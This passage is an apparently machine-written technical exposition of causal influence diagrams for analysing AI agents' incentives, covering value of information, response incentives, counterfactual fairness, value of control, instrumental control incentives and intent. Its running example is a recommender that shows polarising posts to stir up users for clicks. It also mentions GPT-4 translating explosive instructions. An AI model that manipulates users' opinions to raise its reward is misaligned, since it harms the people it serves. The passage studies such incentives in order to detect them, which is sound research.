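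A CID also has to show what the agent remembers. *Influence Diagrams* lists "no forgetting" among the traditional rules, meaning that whatever a person knew for one decision is still available for the next, but a CID has no such rule. If the owner sees a crime report in the morning and still remembers it in the afternoon, the report needs an arrow into both decisions. But a missing arrow doesn't always mean that the agent has forgotten something, because authors sometimes leave out links that would make no difference.

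### Three drawings of a Markov decision process

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reward-driven agent, in three ways. In all three, S, A and R stand for the state, action and reward, and a number gives the time step. Actions are squares and rewards are diamonds.

**Known rules.** Each state points to its reward, and each state and action point to the next state. A dotted arrow runs from each state to the action at the same step:

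S₁ → R₁, S₁ ⋯> A₁, and S₁ and A₁ → S₂

The agent knows the reward rule and the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues leave out links from the past because only the current state matters for the future, though they say including them would be equally fair. In the 2018 convention, all the nodes and arrows in this graph would be solid.

The second drawing represents unknown rules by adding a hidden function node for each one, Θᵀ for transitions and Θᴿ for rewards. Θᵀ points to the states that the transition rule produces, and Θᴿ points to every reward. Neither has an arrow into an action, so links from past states, actions and rewards to later actions are now essential.

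In the slot machine example from the previous section, Θᴿ is the machine's hidden payout rate. The link from the first reward to the second decision raises the expected payoff of that decision from 0.6 to 0.71.

In the 2018 convention, the states, actions and rewards would have solid outlines, and the arrows into later states and rewards would be dashed to represent a single hidden environment node. Replacing that node with separate, unconnected nodes for the two rules, Θᵀ and Θᴿ, adds the assumption that they are independent until the agent starts to observe their effects. If a gambler thinks that machines that jam often also tend to pay out less, the modeller would have to connect the two nodes or merge them.

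**Partly observed states.** In the third drawing, each state also points to an observation, O, and the agent no longer sees the state itself. Dotted arrows run from the observations and past rewards to each action. Past information is useful here even if the agent knows all the rules, because it helps the agent work out which state it is in, as with the corridor robot described earlier.

In the 2018 convention, the states would have dashed outlines and the observations solid ones. The arrows would be solid if the agent knew the rules and dashed if it did not. The CID may not show whether the agent knows the rules. When the rules are unknown, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues suggest keeping the same drawing and treating the rules as part of the hidden state. This is simpler, but the diagram then cannot distinguish an action that changes the reward rule from one that changes something else in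 the state.

A diagram can also represent an agent's choice of a whole policy as a single decision made at the start, instead of a separate decision for each action. *Agent Incentives* uses this more compact form to apply results about single decisions to Markov decision processes.

### Telling dashed lines apart

Dashed and dotted lines have other meanings in related work. In the tradition that follows Pearl, a dashed two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause of two variables. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) uses this notation in a study of how to defend a computer network. It shows that the dashed arrow is equivalent to a shaded node for the hidden cause, with an arrow to each variable.

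*Agent Incentives* uses a dashed arrow in its text for a directed path. "X ⇢ Y" means that one can get from X to Y by following arrows forwards, through any number of other nodes. The path can have length zero, in which case X and Y are the same node.

| Mark | Meaning | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Dashed arrow in the 2018 convention | A causal link whose working is unknown or only partly known | The graph also uses solid and dashed outlines for nodes, and does not mark decisions and utilities with special shapes |
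| Dotted or dashed arrow in a CID | An information link | It ends at a decision node |
| Dashed line with two arrowheads | A hidden common cause | It has an arrowhead at each end |
| X ⇢ Y in running text | A directed path of any length | It appears in a sentence, definition or theorem |

Dashed arrows in figures occasionally stand for whole paths, as in a diagram that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues include with a proof, so it is safest to check the caption.

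Confusing these marks can lead to serious mistakes. Someone who read the 2018 convention's dashed arrow from Burglar to Alarm as a hidden common cause might conclude that burglars have no effect on the alarm. An information link from Call to Go home means that the owner can choose how to respond to a call. Someone who read it as a partly known link might think the response was already fixed but unknown.

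The appearance of nodes also varies. In one diagram, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use dashed outlines for counterfactual variables, which describe what would have happened if nobody had read a question-answering system's answer. Hammar and colleagues shade hidden variables, while Shachter shades observed ones.

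## What an agent has reason to know and respond to

Before it decides, an agent may see some useless information and be unable to see other information that would help it a lot. For a single decision, researchers define these differences by comparing expected utilities or policies, and use the graph to test for them.

### Material observations and the value of information

Let V*(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model M. An observation X is material to a decision D if deleting the information link from X to D lowers this figure:

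V*(M without X → D) < V*(M)

In the burglary example, an owner who answers the phone can reach an expected utility of −0.42. Without the phone, the best policy is never to go home, which gives −1. The call is therefore material, and it raises the owner's best expected utility by 0.58.

We can make the same comparison for a variable that the agent does not see by first adding a link from it to the decision. The gain is the variable's value of information:

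VoI(X) = V*(M with X → D) − V*(M without X → D)

With a camera that showed any burglar, the owner would go home only on the 1 percent of nights when doing so helped, and the expected utility would be −0.10. The owner can already expect −0.42 with the phone, so the camera adds 0.32. The definition excludes anything the decision affects, because an arrow from a consequence back to the choice would create a cycle.

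Suppose the security company also sends a text message whenever it calls. Losing only one of the two messages doesn't change the owner's expected utility, but losing both lowers it by 0.58, so neither is material alone. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, so that the call and the text are material together.

### Responding to something unseen

A material observation affects the decision under every optimal policy. *Agent Incentives* extends this idea to variables that the agent may not see but that influence what it sees. A variable X has a response incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some value x and some setting ε of the noise terms for which

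D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the decision the agent actually makes, and D_x(ε) is the decision it would have made if someone had set X to x. Burglar has a response incentive even though the owner never sees the burglar. When a break-in leads to a call, the owner goes home. If someone had kept the burglar away, there would usually have been no call, and the owner would have stayed at work.

The response incentive replaced the "observation incentive", which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues introduced in 2019. They said that an agent had an observation incentive for any variable with positive value of information. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a pilot would then have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would be valuable, but the pilot's decisions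 could not depend on it, so the term overstated the incentives that shape behaviour. A response incentive requires a causal path from the variable to the decision, and the broken sensors cut that path.

Value of information is still useful as a warning. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out that a diagram may only approximate reality, and that an agent may find a way to see a variable that is hidden from it in the diagram, as when a poker player sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

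### Testing for these incentives on the graph

An observation X is requisite if it is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and all the other observations. In symbols, it is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and Pa_D is the set of observations. The test leaves out utilities that the decision cannot affect, because news about them cannot change which choice is best. To test an unseen variable for value of information, we add a link from it to the decision and check whether it would be requisite.

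Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate the test with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot see. It does see a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance that is based only on the step count. The relevant paths are:

- Step count ← Physical activity → Fitness
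- Walking distance ← Step count ← Physical activity → Fitness

Nothing blocks the first path, so the step count is requisite. The step count blocks the second path, so the walking distance is nonrequisite. The system could benefit from seeing physical activity, which has a direct arrow to fitness.

The tracker's firmware is less obvious. It has no effect on fitness except through the recommendation, but it does affect the step count:

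Firmware → Step count ← Physical activity → Fitness

The step count is a collider on this path, and the system observes it, so the path is open. For example, information that the firmware overcounts would help the system estimate how active the user really is.

Deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation gives the diagram's minimal reduction. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. It admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. In the fitness example, there is such a path from physical activity through the step count to the recommendation, but none from the walking distance, because the reduction deletes its link.

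Deleting several links at once is safe under the graphical test, because if two variables are each d-separated from the utility given the other, they are also d-separated from it as a pair. Probabilistic independence does not always have this property. The call and the text, for example, were each useless given the other but valuable together. The graphical test never discards both.

### Why the tests are sound and complete

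A graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. Improving on a sound and complete test requires more information than the graph contains.

Soundness follows from d-separation. If X is nonrequisite, then once the other observations and the decision are fixed, the expected utility is the same for every value of X. A choice that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X. Some optimal policy therefore uses only requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, intervening on X cannot change anything this policy uses. This rules out a response incentive, which requires every optimal policy to respond to X.

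Completeness is harder to prove. D-connected variables are dependent in at least one model, but an observation can be informative about utility and still be useless for the decision. Suppose the owner might receive a bonus of 5 tonight, whether or not they go home. News of the bonus changes the expected utility of both options equally, so it cannot affect the choice. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a second obstacle. The completeness proof for d-separation relies on choosing the probabilities at every node freely, but an optimal decision has to be optimal given the rest of the model.

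The proofs therefore construct a model in which the observation matters. We can adapt the construction to the fitness tracker by giving each variable the value 1 or −1:

- Physical activity and firmware are independent fair coin flips.
- Step count = Firmware × Physical activity
- Fitness = Recommendation × Physical activity

Firmware with the value −1 reverses the reading. A system that sees both the firmware and the step count can multiply them to recover physical activity. It then matches its recommendation to the result and always gets a utility of 1. If it sees only the step count, either reading leaves the user equally likely to be active or inactive, so every policy has an expected utility of 0.

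For a response incentive on a variable further upstream, *Agent Incentives* adds a switch, a variable X that normally equals 1. The observation equals X times the useful signal. Setting X to 0 erases the signal, and the decisions the agent then makes would earn 0 on average instead of 1, so some of its decisions must have changed.

*Agent Incentives* credits earlier researchers, including Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) and Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), with proving that the test for useful observations is sound. Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove in 1999 that the test is also complete, but their condition, taken literally, held the observation fixed and so could not detect that it was useful. They also assumed that any observation that changes the distribution of utility must be useful. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues published a completeness proof in 2019. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020)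 and Lee and Bareinboim (2020) later proved the same result independently.

### Predicting students' grades

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions, but it does not want the model to treat students differently because of their race or gender. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees the student's high school and gender:

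- Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy
- High school ⋯> Predicted grade and Gender ⋯> Predicted grade
- Predicted grade → Accuracy

High school is requisite because an open path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy go through the predicted grade and are blocked. The direct path is blocked because the test holds the predicted grade fixed. The other path goes from the predicted grade back to high school, and is blocked there because the predictor observes high school. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender to the predicted grade.

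A directed path remains from race through high school to predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. This holds even though the predictor takes gender as an input and not race. Race has no value of information because, once the predictor has the high school as an input, adding race would not improve its prediction of the grade.

Suppose, for example, that two racial groups are equally large. Eighty percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second attend school A, and the rest attend school B. Students average a grade of 70 at school A and 60 at school B. If the utility is minus the squared error, the best predictor predicts 70 for every student from A and 60 for every student from B. Its average prediction is then 68 for the first group and 62 for the second.

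The remedy in *Agent Incentives* is to remove the predictor's access to high school. Gender is then its only observation and is still useless, so no variable has a response incentive. The predictor's best option is to predict 65 for everyone. This raises the mean squared error by 25 and makes the predictions useless for choosing between applicants.

The change also gives race a value of information. A predictor that could see race would predict 68 for one group and 62 for the other, which would remove 9 of the 25 points of error. If the university later added applicants' postcodes, and these correlated with race, the predictor would have reason to use them as a substitute. The table gives the results for both designs.

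| Variable | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that at least one model with the diagram has the incentive.

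### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives are closely related to a definition of fairness that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if, for every decision d, every set of observations o and every pair of values a and a′,

P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

In words, for a person with attribute a about whom the predictor has observed o, each decision must be as likely as it would have been if that person's attribute had been a′.

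The grade predictor fails this test for race. A student from the first group who attended school A has a predicted grade of 70. If the same student had belonged to the second group, there is at least a 75 percent chance that they would have attended school B and had a predicted grade of 60. The exact probability depends on structural equations that no experiment could determine, but the policy is unfair at any probability in this range.

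*Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A randomised policy might change its decision for a particular person while keeping the same overall probabilities, so the proof replaces any fair, optimal randomised policy with one that doesn't randomise. The new policy always takes the first decision, in a fixed order, that the old policy might have taken. It is still optimal, and its decision does not respond to the attribute.

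Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only with respect to attributes that have a directed path to it. Race and gender both have such a path when the school is an input to the predictor, so a badly designed predictor could be unfair about either. The theorem shows that only unfairness about race can be necessary for the best performance. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. For example, if the university gave credit only for exact predictions and two grades were equally likely, a predictor could choose between them by gender without lowering its expected score.

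Critics consider counterfactual fairness too strict, because it condemns any influence of the attribute, even one that runs through a reasonable criterion. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a higher proportion of men than women in the 1970s because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both base admission partly on the applicant's choice of department. The first wants to fill its departments, and the second secretly wants to change its gender balance. The path from gender through department to admission is the same at both, so both diagrams admit a response incentive on gender. But gender has value of information only for the second university, which uses department as a stand-in for gender.

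Carey and colleagues suggest combining the tests, so that a system counts as having an incentive to be unfair about an attribute only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. They apply this to a predictor of car accidents that sees a driver's address and marital status. Race has a response incentive because it affects address, but it has no value of information once the predictor knows the address. Age has value of information but no response incentive, because no causal path leads from it to the prediction. Under the combined test, the predictor therefore has no incentive to be unfair about either race or age.

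That verdict is debatable. In the example, address affects how often accidents are recorded, not how often they happen. The predictor would therefore rate some drivers as riskier because of where they live, which depends partly on race. The combined test treats recorded accidents as the right thing to predict.

### Gaps that a predictor adds

Ashurst and colleagues compare groups rather than asking what would have happened to one person. They ask whether a predictor widens a gap that already exists in its labels, the outcomes it is trained to predict. If Y is the label, Ŷ is the prediction, and a₀ and a₁ are two groups, the "introduced total variation" is:

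ITV = |E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, based on their degree. Eighty percent of the men studied maths and 20 percent studied statistics, and for women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent, so men pass only 1.2 percentage points more often than women. If the designers penalise squared error, the best predictions are 51 percent for mathematicians and 49 percent for statisticians, and the gap between men and women in the predictions is also 1.2 points. If they count only whether each prediction is right or wrong, the best predictions are that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap in the predictions is then 60 points, of which the predictor has introduced 58.8.

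A graph admits such an increase if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, which is common. For squared error and other penalties under which the best prediction is the expected label, the predictor must also lack access to the attribute, and the attribute must have value of information. Gender has no value of information in the hiring example because it doesn't improve the prediction once the degree is known.

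It meets the condition in a second example, where a model uses an early music test to predict the result of a final one. Men and women have equal aptitude and do equally well in the final test. But all men with high aptitude pass the early test, while only 90 percent of women with high aptitude do. Under squared error, the best predictor that uses only the early result gives women an average score 0.04 lower than men's, although the labels have no gap. If the predictor also uses gender, it can correct for the bias in the early test, and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that under penalties of this kind, giving the predictor the sensitive attribute always removes the incentive to widen the gap.

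This counts against the common advice to hide sensitive attributes from a model, but it doesn't satisfy every definition of fairness. The predicted chance falls from 0.905 to 0.903 for women who passed the early test and rises for women who failed it. Gender still has a response incentive, so the predictor remains counterfactually unfair. The gap can also return if an employer or school uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions.

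A smaller overall gap can also hide a new problem. Suppose reviewers give maths and statistics degrees the same score of 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model given only the degree, with the same 80–20 split as before, learns to give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 to 0.72, but the model now penalises statisticians because most of them are women.

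Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables to see how often a possible increase actually occurs. Among 1,000 models that met the general condition, 20 percent had an introduced gap above 0.01 when the penalty depended only on whether answers were right or wrong. Among 1,000 that met the stricter condition, 16 percent had a gap that large under a penalty that favors predicting the expected label. Random models may not resemble real systems, but these results suggest that a graph that allows an incentive is weak evidence that the incentive is large.

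### When a rule is only partly known

Leaving out the hidden function node behind a partly known arrow can reverse these verdicts.

Take the earlier slot machine, where seeing the result of a free first play raised the expected payoff of the gambler's next choice from 0.60 to 0.71. In a drawing without the payout rate, the first result can reach the second payoff only through the gambler's choice:

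First result ⋯> Choice → Second payoff

The test holds the choice fixed, which blocks this path. The first result is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction deletes its link. Once we add the hidden payout rate, Θ, there is a second path, and it is open:

First result ← Θ → Second payoff

The first result is now requisite, which is correct because seeing it is worth 0.11. The payout rate also has a response incentive, because it affects the first result, which affects the choice. A gambler who could see the rate directly would expect 0.75, so its value of information is a further 0.04.

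The theorem itself is not at fault, but it applies only to a graph that includes the hidden node when there is one.

Records of past students help predict a new student's grade because the same unknown rule connects schooling to grades for all of them. If the diagram leaves out this rule, the test will wrongly classify the predictor's training data as useless. The same problem arises for any system that learns from data.

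The test also treats a dashed arrow as a real one. Suppose the university does not know whether gender affects grades, so it draws a dashed arrow from gender to grade. Gender then becomes requisite, and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. The earlier conclusion about gender depended on this arrow being absent.

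## What an agent has reason to influence

An agent may benefit from changing a variable as well as from observing it. There are separate definitions for whether the agent can change the variable and whether it chooses its action in order to do so.

### Value of control

The value of control of a variable X is the gain in attainable expected utility from being allowed to set X:

VoC(X) = max_{π, g} E_π[U_g] − max_π E_π[U]

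Here g is a new rule for X that the agent picks along with its policy π, and U_g is the utility under that rule. The rule can depend only on X's existing parents and noise term.

In the burglary example, an owner who answers the phone expects −0.42. An owner who could keep burglars away would never need to go home and would expect 0, so control of Burglar is worth 0.42. Control of Call is worth 0.32, because the owner could make the phone ring exactly when there is a burglar and would then expect −0.10. Similarly, Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that Mr Jones might value control of the weather forecast because he could make it more accurate.

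A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction (the diagram without the useless information links) has a directed path from X to a utility node. Gender does not meet this condition in the grade-prediction example, because its only path to accuracy starts with a link that the reduction removes.

To see why the test is sound, suppose there is no such path. For any rule the agent gives X, some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. X cannot affect utility under this policy, so restoring X's old rule does not change utility, and the agent could have done equally well without controlling X.

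To prove completeness, *Agent Incentives* gives a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, X is 0 and every later node on the path copies the one before it, so setting X to 1 adds 1 to the utility. If the path runs through the decision, X can be the signal-erasing switch from the proof about response incentives. X is normally 0, which limits the agent's expected utility to at most 0, and setting X to 1 raises this maximum to 1.

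Value of control is too broad a guide to an agent's behaviour. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring this about. In the terminology of 2019, the program had an "intervention incentive" for the resignation, but this does not affect its choice of move, because no move can make the resignation more likely.

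### The instrumental control incentive

The instrumental control incentive counts only the influence that an agent has through its decision. It is present on X if, for every optimal policy π, there are possible observations o and some alternative decision d for which

E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

X_d is the value that X would have taken under d. On the left-hand side, X takes this value, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. This is a nested counterfactual, like the earlier one about the drug and aspirin. Everitt and colleagues describe it as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility.

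The words "some alternative decision" come from Carey and colleagues. *Agent Incentives* gives the formula without specifying which d it applies to. The formula can't apply to every d, because replacing a decision with itself changes nothing.

The graphical test is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

D ⇢ X ⇢ U

This corrects the result in the chess example, because there is a path from the opponent's resignation to winning but none from the program's move to the resignation. A modeller who thinks a strong move might make the opponent resign would add an arrow from the move to the resignation, and the diagram would then correctly allow for the incentive. The test doesn't need the minimal reduction, since a path that leaves the decision can't return to it in a graph without cycles.

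Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would gain from preventing it, but the diagram admits no such incentive on illness because the decision has no effect on who falls ill.

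The proof has two halves. If there is no path from D to X, then X_d equals X whatever the noise terms are, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is no path from X to any utility node, changing X does not change utility, so the two sides are again equal. This half holds for every policy, so a missing path rules out influence through X even for an agent whose policy is not optimal.

For the other half, take any diagram with a path from D through X to U. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy its predecessor, and set everything else to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the path carries that 0 to U and the utility drops to 0, so the incentive is present in this model.

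### A system that recommends posts

*Agent Incentives* gives the following diagram for the system described earlier that picks posts to get clicks:

- Original opinions → Model of the user ⋯> Post
- Original opinions → Influenced opinions → Clicks
- Post → Influenced opinions and Post → Clicks

Every node except the decision admits positive value of control. For instance, the system would gain if the user's original opinions were more convenient, but no post can change what the user thought before seeing it. Only influenced opinions and clicks lie on a path from the post to utility, so only these two admit an instrumental control incentive.

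We need numbers to find out whether the incentive is present. Suppose there is one user. A polarising post always stirs the user up, and a neutral post always leaves the user calm. The table gives invented probabilities of a click.

| Post | Calm user | Stirred user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A neutral post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.5, while a polarising post stirs the user up and gets a click with probability 0.8, so the optimal policy is to show the polarising post. If the system showed that post but the user's opinion stayed as it would have been after a neutral post, the probability of a click would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

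The system gains 0.3 by switching from the neutral post to the polarising one. If the user stayed calm, the switch would lose 0.1, because a calm user likes the polarising post less. Stirring up the user adds 0.4, so the system does better with the polarising post only because of its effect on the user.

Yet the value of control over opinion, which measures what further control would add, is zero in this model. The system already gets 0.8, the highest figure in the table, so setting the user's opinion directly would not improve its result. If polarising posts stirred the user only half the time, they would get 0.6 on average, and full control of opinion would add 0.2.

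*Agent Incentives* calls the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is true of diagrams, because any diagram that admits the incentive on a variable also admits positive value of control for it. But a particular model can have the incentive without positive value of control, as the table shows. A safety check that tested only for positive value of control would therefore pass a system that already had complete control of its users.

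### Intent

An instrumental control incentive means that influence through a variable makes a difference to the result, but this influence may not be the reason for the decision. Suppose a calm user clicked the polarising post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. Holding opinion at calm would still lower the result from 0.8 to 0.6, so the incentive would still be present. But the system would choose the polarising post even if it could not change anyone's opinion, because 0.6 is better than 0.5.

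*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) says, roughly, that an agent intends to affect a variable when it would have no reason to prefer its action if the variable were going to take the same value anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

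Carey adds a reverse test, which takes away the effect of the chosen action instead of giving it to the alternative. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative with lower expected utility. Z is a set of variables that includes X, and Z_π denotes the values those variables take under π. The two tests are:

- additive intent: E_π′[U_{Z_π}] ≥ E_π[U]
- subtractive intent: E_π[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]

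In the additive test, the alternative policy receives the chosen policy's effects on Z and must become at least as good as the chosen one. In the subtractive test, the chosen policy receives the alternative's effects on Z and must become no better than the alternative. In both tests, Z must be minimal, meaning no smaller subset of it would pass.

The table of click rates shows how additive and subtractive intent differ. With a stirred user, the neutral post would get 0.6, still below the polarising post's 0.8, so opinion alone fails the test for additive intent. With a calm user, the polarising post would get 0.4, below the neutral post's 0.5, so opinion passes the test for subtractive intent. The results differ because stirring the user raises the neutral post's click rate by only 0.1, less than the 0.3 gap between the two policies, but raises the polarising post's by 0.4, which is more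 than the gap.

Even with clicks added to the set, the system has no additive intent on opinion. Guaranteeing the same clicks is enough by itself to make the neutral post as good as the polarising one, so a set that also contained opinion would not be minimal. The two posts tie exactly, which is why the test needs "at least as good". An appendix to Carey's thesis restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition with a strict inequality, apparently by mistake. Under that version, the system would not even intend to get clicks.

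Sets of outcomes matter because an agent can have several reasons for an action, and removing one may leave another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people. Suppose he values each death at 50 and expects to escape punishment. If one victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb for the other 50. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed anyway, so the minimal set contains both, and he intends both. If he wanted only one of them dead, the minimal set would contain only that death, and the other would be a side effect.

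This makes additive intent depend on how finely a modeller divides the world into variables. Suppose polarising posts differ from neutral ones in their topic, which affects clicks directly, and in their tone, which stirs the user. The modeller now adds a node for topic between the post and the clicks. A neutral post would get 0.8 if it had the polarising topic and the user were stirred. Neither change is enough alone, so topic and opinion form a minimal set, and the system now has additive intent to influence opinion even though only the model of it has changed.

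The intentions attributed to an agent can also depend on which alternatives its choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and pays 1 in overheads. His chosen programme supports five schools and four clinics, so it is worth 8. A rival programme supports two schools and five clinics, so it is worth 6. If the five schools were guaranteed, the rival would be worth 9, so comparing his choice with every option implies that he intends to support only schools. Comparing it only with doing nothing gives the more sensible answer that he intends to support both, because guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not make inaction worth 8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose a reference set of alternatives.

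Ward and colleagues refine the additive idea by guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings of the noise terms, to exclude luck. For example, a video recommender does not intend a user to keep watching if the user has fallen asleep with the app running. The refinement can reverse the conclusion about opinion. Suppose that whether the user would click a neutral post when calm is independent of whether they would click it when stirred. In 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of cases, the user would click only if stirred. Guaranteeing that the user is stirred in just those cases raises the neutral post's click probability from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes it as good as the polarising one. Carey describes additive intent as equivalent to both earlier definitions, but the thesis proves this only for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

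Despite these differences, intent has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through X to utility. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey proved it for additive and subtractive intent. The main difference in applying the test is that the diagram for intent must represent what the agent believes. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a man driving to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend this death, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

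An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They apply it to an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

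Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, so the refusal is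 not clear evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach them.

### Influence as a means and as a side effect

A recommender can polarise its users without gaining anything from their polarisation. Suppose a polarising post averages 0.8 clicks and a neutral post 0.5, whether the user is calm or stirred. The optimal policy still shows the polarising post, which stirs the user. But the diagram no longer has an arrow from opinion to clicks, which rules out both an instrumental control incentive on opinion and any intent to influence it.

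Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover such cases. It is present on X, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

Here δ measures the distance between two values of X, and c is a threshold above zero. Suppose the baseline policy always shows neutral posts, and the distance is 1 when one policy leaves the user stirred and the other leaves the user calm. The average distance is then 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. The result depends on the baseline, because the optimal policy has no impact compared with a policy that already shows polarising posts.

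A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both descendants of the decision. No path needs to run from X to the utility. If X is not a descendant, no policy can change it. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. For the converse, let both X and the utility copy a decision of 0 or 1. Every optimal policy then sets X to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 leaves it at 0. (Carey's printed definition applies only to variables that are not descendants of the decision, which must be a slip, since the theorem would then never find an impact incentive.)

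The user ends up equally stirred whether this is a means or a side effect, but the two systems would react differently if the designers found a way to stop polarising posts from stirring anyone. In the original model, the system would switch to neutral posts, because 0.5 is better than 0.4. In the side-effect model, it would keep showing polarising posts, which would now be harmless.

The path test does not always separate means from side effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track with one man on it. Suppose the bystander's utility is minus the number of deaths, so pulling the lever gives −1 and doing nothing gives −5. Pulling the lever causes the man's death, which lowers the bystander's utility, so his death lies on a path from the lever to utility. If the lever were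 pulled but the man survived, the utility would be 0 instead of −1. The bystander therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death, even though it is a side effect and the bystander would much prefer him to live.

The subtractive test gives the expected answer that the man's death is not intended, because pulling the lever without killing him would be better than doing nothing. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main line, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. Pulling the lever without hitting him would leave the five dead, for a utility of −5, which is no better than doing nothing, so hitting him is an intended means. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, people typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop.

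For AI systems, the classification can also depend on what the modeller treats as the agent's goal. Carey gives an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about a Q-learner, a reinforcement learner that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the reward itself, the next state of the world lies on a path from the action to utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive. If the utility node is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, the action's effect on the next state is a side effect. The Q-learner is the same in both diagrams, and its influence on the world may be just as finely tuned to reward.

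### Strength and direction

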